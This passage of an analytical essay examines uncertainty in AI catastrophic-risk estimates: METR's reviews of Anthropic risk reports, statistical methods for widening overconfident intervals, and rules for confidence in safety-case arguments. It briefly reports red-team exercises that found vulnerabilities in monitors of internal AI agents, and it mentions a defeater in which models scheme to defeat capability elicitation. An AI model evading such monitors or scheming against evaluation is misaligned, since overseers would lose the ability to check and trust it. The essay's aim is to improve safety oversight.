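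Anthropic publishes reports arguing that the catastrophic risk from its models is low, and METR has reviewed several of them. *METR's Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report (2025)* agreed that the models then in use posed little risk of sabotage. Anthropic's February 2026 report argued that the risk from models automating research was very low, but METR's May 2026 review found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. A survey of Anthropic's staff had too few participants and badly framed questions, and the company had counted one missing answer as a "no". Because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

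In its August 2026 report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its safety policy used a doubling of the rate of progress as an early-warning threshold. According to Brinsa, Anthropic expressed more doubt in the private version of the report, which METR was able to read. The central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

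Brinsa reports that METR used the private figures to calculate that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

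The public wording therefore understated the acceleration mostly by leaving out the uncertainty. METR later estimated a factor of 1.9, with an interval up to 2.8. If one treats that interval as a probability distribution centred on 1.9, there is about a 40% chance that the true figure is above 2. "Not yet by a factor of 2" would then have only about a 60% chance of being true, although it was presented as a finding.

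METR had far more access for its November conclusions than for its earlier reviews. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on the computing power used for training, staff numbers and internal surveys. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. It did not request or receive access to the unreleased models, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests for information.

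Readers outside the company can check only part of the argument. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers can't tell whether they would have interpreted it the same way. According to Brinsa, the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said many of the conclusions matched his own and conceded that the redactions made the work harder to check.

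Some of the remaining evidence is weak. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. A researcher who writes code 12 times faster may still wait just as long for a training run. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration and guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for about 80% of it. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so it is unclear how far it applies to more complex work.

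*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the August report, explains that the company also changed its assessment of known chemical and biological weapons after disclosing a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that screen for dangerous requests. An uncertainty interval around a model's test score could not have accounted for this, because the fault was in the safeguards. In the same report, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". According to a news report on Webull, the company thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but chose the higher rating because it was uncertain.

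METR lists two exercises in 2026, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, in which outside testers spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor the companies' internal AI agents. METR reports that both found new vulnerabilities. Two exercises are too few to estimate how often such testing does so, but they are direct evidence that the developers' own lists of weaknesses were incomplete.

METR's agreement that the risk was low is weaker support than it seems, because "low" has no number attached and a year without a catastrophe is likely whether the risk was one in a hundred or one in a million. The reviews also differed in depth and independence. METR read only the internal version of the August report for its October 2026 review of the section on misalignment, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes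 settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic redacted nothing and that none of their conclusions changed.

### Intervals from language models

Analysts increasingly ask language models for estimates, so the models' intervals need the same check. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein et al., 2025) tested several models on estimation questions that require rough reasoning from a few known facts. On average, the models' 99% intervals contained the true answer only 65% of the time. Their miss rate of 35%, which should have been 1%, was not much better than the 40% miss rate of Alpert and Raiffa's students when asked for 99.8% intervals. Models released after 2025 may do better.

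A model could match superforecasters on ForecastBench, which scores the probabilities of events, and still state ranges for quantities that are far too narrow. Extreme probabilities are also a weakness of automated forecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of results from the forecasting platform Metaculus, reports on a survey of people who build forecasting bots. Among the winning bots, capping predictions at a maximum and minimum was the practice most strongly associated with better results (a correlation of 0.48).

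Capping a forecasting bot's confidence can improve its score under a common rule, in which the penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. If an event happens, a bot that gave it a 0.1% chance receives a penalty of 6.9, while a bot that never goes below 2% receives 3.9. If the event doesn't happen, the cap adds only about 0.02 to the penalty. The cap therefore improves the average score if events that the bot would otherwise give a 0.1% chance happen more than about once in 160 times.

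### One trend counted many times

Most of the large errors in this record were underestimates of what AI could do, including the forecasts for MATH, FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro, Cybench, the virology test and the Millennium problems. The exceptions are SWE-bench Verified, much of *AI 2027*, the company leaders' predictions and the 2021 forecast about altered images.

These errors are less independent than the length of the list suggests, because the same few companies produced nearly all the results, using similar methods and rapidly growing budgets. One mistaken assumption about how fast the trend would run could make all the forecasts wrong. The record covers about five years and perhaps one or two changes of pace, which is too little to estimate reliably how often 95% intervals miss, let alone 99.9% intervals.

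Counting forecasts before their dates have passed also exaggerates the share that underestimated progress. A benchmark record can only rise, so a prediction of 32% by the end of 2026 failed as soon as a model scored well above that, but a prediction that is too high can't fail until its date arrives. The fairest comparison uses only forecasts whose dates have passed, and it shows a weaker tendency to underestimate. Of the four benchmark forecasts for the end of 2025, two were clearly too low and one was too high.

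When a developer argues that a model lacks a dangerous ability, the harmful error is an underestimate. Widening the forecast interval equally in both directions would correct only part of this error, because the middle of the forecast was also too low. But a fixed upward correction could soon become too large, because forecasters learn. Todd says he had recognised his mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate after that.

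## Widening an interval from the record of past errors

An evaluator who accepts that stated intervals are often too narrow still has to decide how much to widen a particular interval. The simplest formulas compare several results for the same quantity, so they can't be applied to a single estimate of catastrophic risk. A reader of a safety case could instead use formulas based on the pattern of errors in past work.

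### One factor for every result

The oldest method comes from Raymond Birge, who recommended the 1942 value for the speed of light. Suppose n laboratories report values xᵢ with standard uncertainties uᵢ, and x̄ is their average, weighted by 1/uᵢ². The Birge ratio is

R = √[ Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²/uᵢ² ÷ (n − 1) ].

If the stated uncertainties are sound and the errors are independent, R should be close to 1. If R is larger, the analyst multiplies every stated uncertainty by R. This leaves the average unchanged and increases its uncertainty by the same factor. For example, the results 10 ± 1 and 16 ± 1 have an average of 13 ± 0.7. R is √18, or about 4.2, so the corrected average is 13 ± 3, a range that just reaches both results.

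Physicists still use this method routinely. *A simple tool for weighted averaging of inconsistent data sets* (2024) calls it one of the pillars of the statistical work of CODATA and the Particle Data Group. *171Yb Reference Data* (2025), a compilation of measurements on an isotope of ytterbium, lists the ratio beside each average whose uncertainty was enlarged, so readers can see where the measurements conflict.

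The Particle Data Group's *Review of Particle Physics* (2024) explains that the group can't tell which experiments understated their errors, so it assumes that all of them did so by the same factor. If the ratio is 1 or less, the group leaves the uncertainty alone. If the ratio is very large, it may give no average, or make an educated guess at the error. It ignores the least precise experiments when calculating the ratio, because including them could hide a disagreement among the precise ones.

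Merkatas, Toman and colleagues (2019), in *Shades of Dark Uncertainty and Consensus Value for the Newtonian Constant of Gravitation*, calculated a Birge ratio of 3.6 for 16 measurements of G. CODATA multiplied the stated uncertainties by a slightly larger factor, 3.9, to bring every result within two standard uncertainties of the average. Merkatas and colleagues consider that rule too strict, because there is a 53% chance that at least one of 16 sound results will fall outside that range. Their own best fit was a factor of 3.5, with a 95% interval from 2.2 to 4.6, so 16 measurements don't determine the factor very well.

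Like CODATA's rule, the Birge ratio cannot detect an error that all the results share. It is only about 0.2 for the four measurements of the speed of light from 1935 to 1941, which shared such an error. The Particle Data Group warns that sometimes most of the data are wrong and the outliers are right.

### Dark uncertainty

Multiplying by a common factor makes sense if hidden errors are larger in the less precise experiments. But a hidden fault may be just as large in a precise experiment as in a rough one. Many analysts therefore add an error instead:

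xᵢ = μ + λᵢ + εᵢ.

Here μ is the true value, εᵢ is an error whose standard deviation is the uncertainty uᵢ that the laboratory stated, and λᵢ is a further error that nobody allowed for. The λᵢ vary around zero with a standard deviation τ, so the total uncertainty of each result is √(uᵢ² + τ²). Statisticians call τ dark uncertainty because it shows up only when someone compares independent results.

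Possolo and Meija (2022), in *Measurement Uncertainty*, give a quick way to estimate dark uncertainty. They took 22 recent values of the Hubble constant, which had a standard deviation of 2.76 and a median stated uncertainty of 1.95. The dark uncertainty is then roughly √(2.76² − 1.95²), or 1.95, the same as the median stated uncertainty. It can be far larger than the stated uncertainties. When 22 laboratories each measured the arsenic in an extract of kudzu (a climbing vine) three times, the dark uncertainty was about 20 times the median uncertainty calculated from the scatter of the three readings.

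Adding a common term to the stated uncertainties can give quite a different average from multiplying them by a common factor. In the measurements of G, the smallest stated uncertainty is 0.000078 and the largest is 0.00099, in the usual units. Multiplying by a common factor leaves the most precise result with 161 times the weight of the least precise one. Adding the dark uncertainty of 0.00056 that Merkatas and colleagues report for a standard method reduces that ratio to four, and the recommended value falls from 6.67429 ± 0.00013 to 6.67399 ± 0.00025.

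Merkatas and colleagues object that both methods penalise results near the consensus as heavily as those far from it. Their alternative assigns each result, with some probability, to groups with different amounts of dark uncertainty, so it can add more uncertainty to outlying results. This seems fairer when the consensus is right, but it penalises the wrong laboratory if the outlier is right and the others share a fault.

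Like the Birge ratio, dark uncertainty does not account for an error shared by all the measurements, because the λᵢ are assumed to average out to zero. Possolo and Meija call this assumption debatable. Even with the widened uncertainty, their combined value for the Hubble constant was 71.69 ± 0.66, still 5.1 combined standard uncertainties from the 67.36 ± 0.54 derived from the cosmic microwave background.

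This method would suit some of the evidence in a safety case. Suppose three teams test the same model on 50 hacking puzzles each and report scores of 12%, 25% and 31%. Each score has a sampling error of about 6 percentage points, but the standard deviation of the three scores is 9.7 points, which implies a dark uncertainty of about 7.6 points. More puzzles would not reduce the dark uncertainty, because it comes from differences in how the teams work. The estimate is very rough with only three teams, and it does not include errors that all three share.

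### When the stated uncertainty is itself uncertain

The Birge ratio, and dark uncertainty in its usual form, widen the normal curve without making its tails heavier. Bailey fitted a Student-t distribution, which has heavier tails, to thousands of differences between pairs of results, and from those fits he derived the curve for a single result. That curve has 2.4 degrees of freedom and a central width of 0.9 stated uncertainties for particle physics, 2.8 and 1.0 for medicine, and 1.8 and 0.7 for nuclear physics. In all three fields, a 95% interval has to extend about 3.3 stated standard uncertainties each way instead of 1.96, provided that the results share no error.

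An analyst can apply such a curve to a single estimate because the pattern of errors comes from other people's measurements. This adds the assumption that the estimate resembles those measurements.

A Student-t curve also arises if one treats the stated uncertainty as an estimate that may be wrong, an approach that the particle physicist Glen Cowan has developed. When a standard uncertainty comes from a limited number of readings, its own relative error r is about 1/√(2ν), where ν is the number of degrees of freedom. An analyst can turn this round and choose

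ν = 1/(2r²).

If the stated uncertainty could easily be wrong by 30% (r = 0.3), ν is 5.6 and a 95% interval extends 2.5 standard uncertainties each way. If it could easily be wrong by 50% (r = 0.5), ν is 2 and the interval extends 4.3 standard uncertainties each way. Unlike a common scale factor, this model lets a laboratory with a good record have a smaller r than the others. *Alternative to the application of PDG scale factors* (2020) mentions a similar model, in which each measurement has its own randomly drawn scale factor. For a single estimate, the data contain no information about r, so someone has to supply it from judgement or from past errors.

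### Shlyakhter's correction

Shlyakhter took this information from past errors. Let t be the true standard deviation of an error divided by the stated one. He assumed that t is never below 1, because experts are mostly overconfident, and that above 1 it follows half of a normal curve with spread u:

f(t) = (1/u) √(2/π) exp[−(t − 1)²/(2u²)].

The true standard deviation is then on average 1.8 times the stated one if u = 1, and 3.4 times if u = 3.

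For a known t, the normalised error x follows a normal curve with standard deviation t. The chance of an error of at least x in either direction is erfc(x/(t√2)), where erfc is a standard function for the area in the tails of the normal curve. Averaging over all the possible values of t gives

S(x) = ∫ f(t) erfc(x/(t√2)) dt, with t running from 1 to infinity.

The tail of this curve reflects a trade-off. A large error is more likely when t is large, by a factor of roughly exp[−x²/(2t²)]. But large values of t are themselves rare, by a factor of roughly exp[−t²/(2u²)]. The product of the two is greatest when t² = ux, where it equals exp(−x/u). So the chance of a large error falls exponentially with x, much more slowly than under the normal curve, where it falls with the exponential of x². For u of at least 1 and x of at least 3, Shlyakhter offers a shortcut that is accurate enough for quick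 estimates:

S(x) ≈ exp[−x/(0.7u + 0.6)].

His collections of physical measurements suggest a u of about 1, and the population and energy projections suggest a u of about 3. Setting S(x) to 0.05 gives the corrected 95% interval, which extends 3.8 stated standard uncertainties each way if u = 1 and 8.1 if u = 3. A stated 95% interval contains the true value only about 74% of the time if u = 1, and about 52% of the time if u = 3.

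The correction can err in both directions. Since t can't be less than 1, it always widens an interval, even for work like the Pantheon+ catalogue, whose uncertainties were already too wide. It also still gives very large errors too low a probability. Bailey points out that the studies that found exponential tails had all excluded some data, and that even in the remaining data, errors beyond about five standard uncertainties were more common than an exponential curve predicts. In 1996 the German national measurement institute reported a value of G that was 50 standard uncertainties from the accepted one, and it took eight years to trace the fault to a mistaken assumption about one component. On Shlyakhter's curve, even with u = 3, an error that large has a chance of less than 1 in 10 million, compared with about 1 in 12,000 on Bailey's curve for a single result in particle physics.

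### A risk of one in a million

Suppose a safety case puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a million per year, with a 95% interval from one in 10 million to one in 100,000. A regulator wants to know how likely the true risk is to be above one in 10,000.

Because the interval is a factor in each direction, the calculation uses powers of ten. The estimate is 10⁻⁶ and the interval runs from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁵, one power of ten each way. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard uncertainties, so one standard uncertainty is 1/1.96, or 0.51 powers of ten. The regulator's figure of 10⁻⁴ is two powers of ten above the estimate, which gives

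x = 2/0.51 = 3.92.

Under a normal curve, the chance of an error that large in the dangerous direction is 0.004%, or about 1 in 23,000. Shlyakhter's shortcut covers errors in both directions, so the result has to be halved:

- with u = 1, ½ exp(−3.92/1.3) = ½ × 0.049 = 2.5%;
- with u = 3, ½ exp(−3.92/2.7) = ½ × 0.234 = 12%.

The full integral gives 2.4% and 11%, so the shortcut introduces little error here. The table adds two other levels of risk. Its first row uses the full integral because the shortcut does not hold for such a small x.

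| Chance that the true risk exceeds | Normal curve | u = 1 | u = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.5% | 13% | 24% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.004% | 2.5% | 12% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0000002% | 0.5% | 6% |

In the middle row, correcting with u = 1 multiplies the chance by about 550. Raising u from 1 to 3 multiplies it by less than five. So correcting at all matters much more than which of the two values of u is used. The choice of curve also matters little at this distance, since Bailey's curve for particle physics gives 1.7%. The curves diverge further out. For a risk above 1 in 100, the full integral with u = 1 gives 0.07% and Bailey's curve gives 0.4%.

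With u = 1, the upper end of the corrected 95% interval is about 1 in 11,000. With u = 3, the interval runs from about 1 in 14 billion to 1 in 74, so wide that the regulator learns almost nothing from it. The u = 3 curve also puts more than 0.5% of the probability on yearly risks above 100%, which are impossible. Shlyakhter recognised that long tails can lead to absurd conclusions, and proposed cutting them off wherever outside knowledge sets a firm limit. That knowledge is often vague, and he left open how to handle such cases.

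These percentages are the chances that the estimate is too low by a given amount, not yearly risks of catastrophe. They still affect the average risk, because a small chance of a very high risk can account for most of that average.

### Which past errors resemble an AI risk estimate

The two values of u come from data that have little to do with AI. A model's score on a test is a measurement, so u = 1 is a reasonable starting point for its error bar. A forecast of what models will be able to do in two years is more like the energy and population projections, because it depends on budgets and other people's decisions. But u = 3 is unreliable for such forecasts, because the energy forecasters probably never meant their ranges as intervals for the outcome. A forecaster who deliberately gives a 95% interval may be less overconfident.

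Estimates of reactor and spacecraft accidents are the closest in subject to a catastrophe estimate, but there are far too few to fit a curve. The worldwide rate of core melts was about four times the estimate by Rasmussen's team. If the team's factor-of-five range was a 95% interval, the error is 1.7 standard uncertainties, which is unremarkable whether u is 0, 1 or 3. NASA management's figure for the shuttle was wrong by much more, but it came with no interval, so its error can't be expressed in standard uncertainties.

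Shlyakhter faced a similar gap when he applied his method to sea-level rise, because nobody had yet checked old sea-level forecasts against the outcome. He used u = 1 as a lower estimate of the unsuspected uncertainty. The forecast was a rise of 33 ± 32 centimetres by 2050, and he put the chance of more than 150 centimetres at 1.8%. He gives this as 3,400 times the chance under a normal curve, which looks too high. From 33 ± 32, a normal curve gives about 0.013% and u = 1 gives about 3%, a little over 200 times as much. On either calculation, the chance of an extreme rise becomes large enough to matter for policy.

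The same reasoning supports u = 1 as a minimum for AI. The physicists in Shlyakhter's data could repeat their experiments and compare results with colleagues. An assessor of catastrophic risk can do neither, so the assessor is unlikely to judge uncertainty better than they did. No comparable argument supports any particular higher value. A reader could reasonably calculate the result for both u = 1 and u = 3 and see whether the decision changes.

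Developers could also build a better reference set. Each time they predict a test score with an interval, they can later calculate the normalised error, and a few dozen such errors from several models would allow a rough estimate of u. That estimate would apply to predictions of test scores, but an estimate of yearly catastrophe risk also depends on how many people will attempt an attack and how often safeguards fail. Good predictions of test scores are weak evidence about either.

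### Does a default factor punish careful work?

Shlyakhter acknowledged that a default factor ignores how good a particular study is, and it may be much better than the average study in the reference data. Bailey's data include six national laboratories that had a good record when comparing physical standards. If the curve fitted to those comparisons applied to the example, the chance of a risk above one in 10,000 would be about 0.07%, instead of 2.5% with u = 1. Even 0.07% is 16 times the figure from the normal curve. But the same laboratories did much worse at chemical analysis, so a developer's general reputation for careful work is a poor reason to waive the factor.

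Multiplying every interval by a default factor creates a more serious unfairness. The factor corrects for the average overconfidence of a group, so it widens the intervals of candid members too much and those of careless members too little. For example, if one developer admits to an uncertainty of a factor of 100 either way and another carelessly claims a factor of 3, correcting with u = 1 makes each interval 1.94 times as wide on a logarithmic scale. The candid developer's factor becomes about 7,600 and the careless developer's becomes about 8.

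Widening an interval can also correct for the same doubt twice. In a calculation of children's cancer risk from benzene in soil, Shlyakhter found that u = 1 gave about the same high estimate as multiplying pessimistic values for the inputs. He warned that the match was a coincidence. Even so, if a developer has already used pessimistic inputs, a reader who then applies u = 1 may be adding a second allowance for error of similar size. Particle physicists have a version of this problem. *Alternative to the application of PDG scale factors* notes that experimental teams have sometimes enlarged their errors before the data are combined. Enlarging them again can also move the average, because it changes the weights of the results.

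Widening an interval is not always the cautious choice. One study of electricians exposed to electromagnetic fields found three times the usual risk of leukaemia, with a 95% interval from 1.3 to 7.0. Widened with u = 1, the interval runs from about 0.6 to 15, so the study no longer rules out that the exposure is harmless. Shlyakhter thought it premature to conclude from such a calculation that there was no danger, partly because many errors in these studies tend to hide a real effect. Similarly, if an experiment found that a model helped novices build a weapon, a developer could cite the record of overconfident science to dismiss the warning.

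### Would assessors narrow their intervals in anticipation?

If a regulator announced that it would double the width of every interval, an assessor could cancel the correction by halving the interval first. Even an honest assessor might leave out the usual allowance for unknown errors, knowing that the regulator will add one. The incentive to understate errors is not new, since Youden suspected that laboratories did so partly to give their results more weight in averages. Any estimate of how many AI assessors would respond to it would be a guess.

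To address the general worry about default factors, Shlyakhter proposed that analysts first determine the uncertainty by a standard method, then apply the factor as a separate, clearly stated last step so that anyone can undo it. The Particle Data Group does much the same, and readers can recover the original error by dividing the quoted error by the scale factor. For AI, this would mean publishing the original interval, the value of u and the corrected interval together. Doing so would expose double counting and let readers substitute a smaller correction if they think the developer deserves one.

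The procedure works less well when assessors anticipate it, because a reader who can undo the factor still can't restore an allowance that an assessor silently left out. The first step also requires a standard method, which exists for counting errors in a test score but not for an expert's judgement of catastrophe risk. Nobody can say afterwards how much doubt the expert had already included. Shlyakhter would have preferred experts to include suitable safety factors themselves, but when the experts work for the developer, this lets the party with the most to gain from a small u choose it. In the example, a regulator who tolerates a 5% chance of a risk above one in 10,000 would accept the case with u = 1 and reject it with u = 3. Someone other than the developer should therefore fix u before seeing the estimate.

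Basing the factor on each developer's own record would help more. If a developer halves its stated uncertainties, its normalised errors double and the next estimate of u rises, so its later intervals are widened more. This works for predictions of test scores, which developers can check within weeks, but for the yearly risk of a catastrophe there would be no errors to measure until one had happened.

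### An estimate of the wrong quantity

All these methods assume that the estimate and the true value refer to the same thing. Suppose the figure of one in a million covers only people who misuse the model through the company's own interface, and the developer never considered that someone might steal the model. If theft adds a risk of 1 in 1,000, the total risk is about a thousand times the estimate, an error of 5.9 stated standard uncertainties. The corrected interval with u = 1 is too narrow to include the total risk. The interval with u = 3 includes it, but only because it extends to 1 in 74 and so would include nearly any value.

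Widening also extends the interval in both directions. With u = 3, there is a 12% chance that the risk is above one in 10,000 and an equal chance that it is below one in 100 million. But an omitted danger can only raise the total risk. A reviewer who suspects an omission should estimate the risk from the omitted danger and add it to the total, or reduce confidence in the argument as a whole.

Test scores raise a similar problem, because multiplying the stated uncertainty by a fixed factor widens the interval less as the test grows. If a model solves 12% of 50 puzzles, the standard uncertainty is 4.6 percentage points, and a corrected 95% interval with u = 1 extends about 17 points each way. If it solves 12% of 800 similar puzzles, the interval extends only 4.4 points each way, even though solving puzzles differs just as much from attacking a real power grid. An added term like dark uncertainty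 would not shrink as the number of puzzles grows, but evaluators couldn't estimate it from three teams' results on the same puzzles. They would have to compare puzzle scores with performance in realistic attacks.

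## Confidence in the argument of an AI safety case

When a safety case has overlooked a danger, its argument is wrong, and widening the interval around the estimated risk does not correct it. A reader has to judge how likely the whole argument is to be sound, which is hard to do at a glance because a safety case may contain dozens of claims that each look well supported. Engineers have therefore devised rules for deriving confidence in the top-level claim from confidence in individual pieces of evidence.

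### From evidence to the top-level claim

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, define confidence in a claim as an assessor's subjective probability that it is true. Assurance 2.0 is their method for building and checking safety cases. Assessors start with claims about what someone measured and work up to the conclusions those claims support. Suppose they are 80% confident in a claim about how thoroughly testers exercised a program, and 90% confident that the conditions for relying on it hold, for example that the tests ran on the final version of the software. Their confidence that the program contains no leftover code that a fault could set running is then 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95, or 68%. The factor of 0.95 is there because thorough testing does not quite prove that such code is absent.

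Further up, one claim usually depends on several subclaims. Suppose there are five, all of which must be true, and the assessors hold each with 99% confidence. If the subclaims are independent, the product rule gives

0.99⁵ = 95.1%.

The sum-of-doubts rule adds up the subclaims' chances of being false. If five subclaims each have a 1% chance of being false, the sum is 5%, so confidence in the top-level claim is at least 95%. This bound holds however the subclaims are related, because the chance that at least one is false cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances.

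Suppose that claims people hold with 99% confidence actually fail one time in ten. Nobody has measured the rate for AI safety cases, but Alpert and Raiffa's students did worse than that with their 98% intervals, even after training. At a one-in-ten failure rate, confidence in a case that looked 95% certain would fall to 0.9⁵, or 59%, under the product rule and to 50% under the sum-of-doubts rule.

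The true figure depends on how likely the subclaims are to fail together. If one mistaken assumption would make all five subclaims false, and nothing else could make any of them false, confidence in the top-level claim is 90%. If no two subclaims can fail together, it is 50%.

### Why Bloomfield and Rushby changed their rules

In December 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending either rule for general use. Both rules reduce confidence at every level, so the figure at the top of a large argument is always very low, whatever its shape. Supporting a claim with a second, different kind of evidence strengthens the case, but the rules count it as one more thing that could be false.

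Under the new method, assessors first identify why a claim has several subclaims. Diverse subclaims support the same conclusion by different means, such as testing a program by running it and analyzing its code without running it. The conclusion is in doubt only where both leave doubt, so the assessors multiply the doubts. If they are 95% confident in the testing and 90% in the analysis, the remaining doubt is 5% × 10%, or 0.5%, and their confidence is 99.5%.

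Partitioned subclaims each cover a separate share of the possible situations, so the assessors average their confidence in the subclaims, weighted by those shares. Suppose 60% of the risk comes from one hazard alone, 30% from another alone and 10% from everything else. If confidence in the three subclaims is 90%, 95% and 80%, the weighted average is 90.5%.

Cumulative subclaims describe steps that each depend on the success of the earlier steps. The assessors multiply the conditional probabilities of these steps, meaning the probability that each step succeeds if the earlier ones did. The old product rule is exactly right for such a chain, provided that it uses these conditional probabilities.

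The table shows how much the choice of rule matters. It follows Bloomfield and Rushby's example, which starts with 90%, 85% and 80% confidence in three subclaims. In the chain, the second and third figures rise to 89% and 95% because they are conditional on the earlier steps succeeding.

| How the subclaims are related | Rule | Confidence in the parent claim |
|---|---|---|
| All needed, relationship unknown | Sum of doubts | at least 55% |
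| All needed, independent | Product | 61% |
| Each step depends on earlier ones | Product of conditional probabilities | 76% |
| Separate parts of equal weight | Average | 85% |
| Complete overlap | Highest single figure | 90% |
| Diverse and independent | Product of doubts | 99.7% |

The doubt ranges from 45% to 0.3%, a factor of 150, so an assessor who wants a high figure has a strong incentive to call the subclaims diverse. Bloomfield and Rushby guard against this by making diversity a separate claim. If the assessors are only 90% confident that testing and code analysis are sufficiently independent, overall confidence falls from 99.5% to 89.5%. That is lower than necessary, because testing alone had justified 95%. Using 95% for the case where the two are not sufficiently independent would give 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%.

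The average confidence across subclaims is easier to misuse in an AI safety case. It suits a claim that a system will cope with whichever hazard arises. But a claim that a model poses no unacceptable risk is true only if it holds for cyberattacks, biological weapons, sabotage and every other danger considered. If confidence is 90% in each of five independent subclaims, one per danger, the average is 90%, but the chance that all five are true is 59%.

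For more complicated relationships, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a Bayesian belief network, a diagram of which claims depend on which, with a probability for each combination. In their example, testers judge a program against a standard that may be wrong. An incorrect program passes 33% of the time. If the testers first require a specification that is easy to test, the rate falls to 13%. They made these numbers up, and value the exercise because it exposes the weak point. An AI evaluation has a similar weak point if an automatic grader marks dangerous answers as harmless.

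### Correcting the inputs for overconfidence

The new method still depends on probabilities that assessors or other experts supply. They may adjust the result by a factor of their choice, but the method has no correction based on past errors. The next table compares the rules' results when the stated 99% is justified for every subclaim and when only 90% is.

| Argument | Each subclaim at 99% | Each subclaim at 90% | Increase in doubt |
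|---|---|---|---|
| Five subclaims, all needed, product | 95.1% | 59% | 8 times |
| Five subclaims, all needed, sum of doubts | 95% | 50% | 10 times |
| Five equal parts, average | 99% | 90% | 10 times |
| Two diverse subclaims, product of doubts | 99.99% | 99% | 100 times |

The rule for diverse subclaims gives the highest confidence, but it is also the most sensitive to overconfidence because the errors in the doubts multiply. Even the 99% figure assumes that the two subclaims are independent, and different methods can share an error, as methods of measuring the speed of light did around 1940.

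The inputs need correcting if anyone will use the final figure to accept or reject a system. The best correction would be based on how often the assessors were right about earlier claims. Correction matters less when the same assessors compare two versions of one argument, since their overconfidence probably affects both. Bloomfield and Rushby intend the figures mainly for such comparisons and for deciding where more work is worthwhile. They would calculate the figures only after reviewers had checked the logic and dealt with the known defeaters.

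### A cyber-misuse argument with numbers

Barrett and colleagues applied the two older rules to part of the cyber safety case template by Goemans and colleagues. They examined the claim that the developer could detect a new kind of attack and take the model offline within seven days. This claim has three subclaims: monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff revise the safety case within the next five days, and the company withdraws the model within one day after that.

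They chose illustrative probabilities for the evidence and for the conditions attached to it:

- detection, 0.6 × 0.8 = 48%;
- revision, 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%;
- withdrawal, 0.8 × 0.7 = 56%.

They also assumed an 80% chance that no delays occur between the steps. Multiplying all the probabilities gives 17%, and the sum-of-doubts bound is zero. Bloomfield and Rushby later re-examined this example and concluded that multiplication was correct because each step depends on the one before. Their new method therefore does not raise the figure.

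To reach 95% confidence in this one claim, each of the seven inputs would have to be about 99.3%. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify such confidence in, for example, a prediction that executives will shut down a profitable product. If claims stated at 99.3% failed one time in ten, the same calculation would give 48%. The complete safety case would have many more claims.

Barrett and colleagues had no human experts, so they used 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, in 40 roles such as economist and policy analyst. They followed the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. The process ran for up to five rounds and stopped early if the standard deviation of the estimates fell below 10 percentage points. On 100 forecasting questions whose answers were known, the panel was better calibrated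 than the human forecasters on Metaculus.

The panel then estimated the chance that each of the template's eight defeaters was true. It put seven of them, including a biased choice of tasks, between 62% and 73%. It put the eighth, that models scheme and so defeat attempts to bring out their abilities by further training, at only 19%. If the eight were independent, the chance that all of them are false would be about 1 in 3,700. Barrett and colleagues expect developers to fix most of these problems before relying on such a case. The panel did not rate the evidence itself, although Barrett and colleagues suggest that the same procedure could be used to do so.

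Across ten runs of the procedure, each estimate had a standard deviation of only 4 to 7 points, which Barrett and colleagues count as an advantage. Reproducible estimates are easier for outsiders to check, but they can all be wrong in the same direction. Fifty copies of one model have the same training and probably make most of the same mistakes. The procedure also gave the most weight to copies whose answers changed least between rounds, which rewards a copy for keeping its answer whether or not the answer is right. Barrett and colleagues expect human experts to do the work in the near future, perhaps with help from language models.

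The hardest problem was assessing the risk created by the remaining doubt about the monitoring for new kinds of attack. Assurance 2.0 requires this assessment, but it is circular because it means estimating the harm from an attack nobody can yet describe. Barrett and colleagues suggest putting more effort into resilience, so that society can withstand an attack that the monitoring misses.

They also found no agreed level of confidence at which a case is good enough, and they think even 95% could be far too low for the most dangerous systems. They cite an interview study in which 13 of 19 safety practitioners had negative views of quantitative methods and only one had a positive view.

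Rough numbers were more useful for deciding which doubt to investigate first. Barrett and colleagues score each doubt, or "defeater", by adding the chance that it is true to the gain in confidence if it proves false, then dividing by the effort of finding out. Evidence that attacks can go unnoticed for weeks scored (0.75 + 0.08)/0.6, or 1.38. Evidence that managers might ignore the shutdown procedure scored (0.65 + 0.03)/0.8, or 0.85, so the first doubt takes priority. The gains in confidence are so small that they hardly affect these scores, and a team would have to choose weights to make them count for more.

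Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers assess confidence in this systematic way as AI becomes more capable, even though they don't trust the absolute figures. They also call for common guidelines on methods. Because a developer's own team has a motive to conclude that its system is safe, they want outsiders whose job is to find faults in the safety case, like a prosecutor facing a defence lawyer.

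### If the argument is flawed

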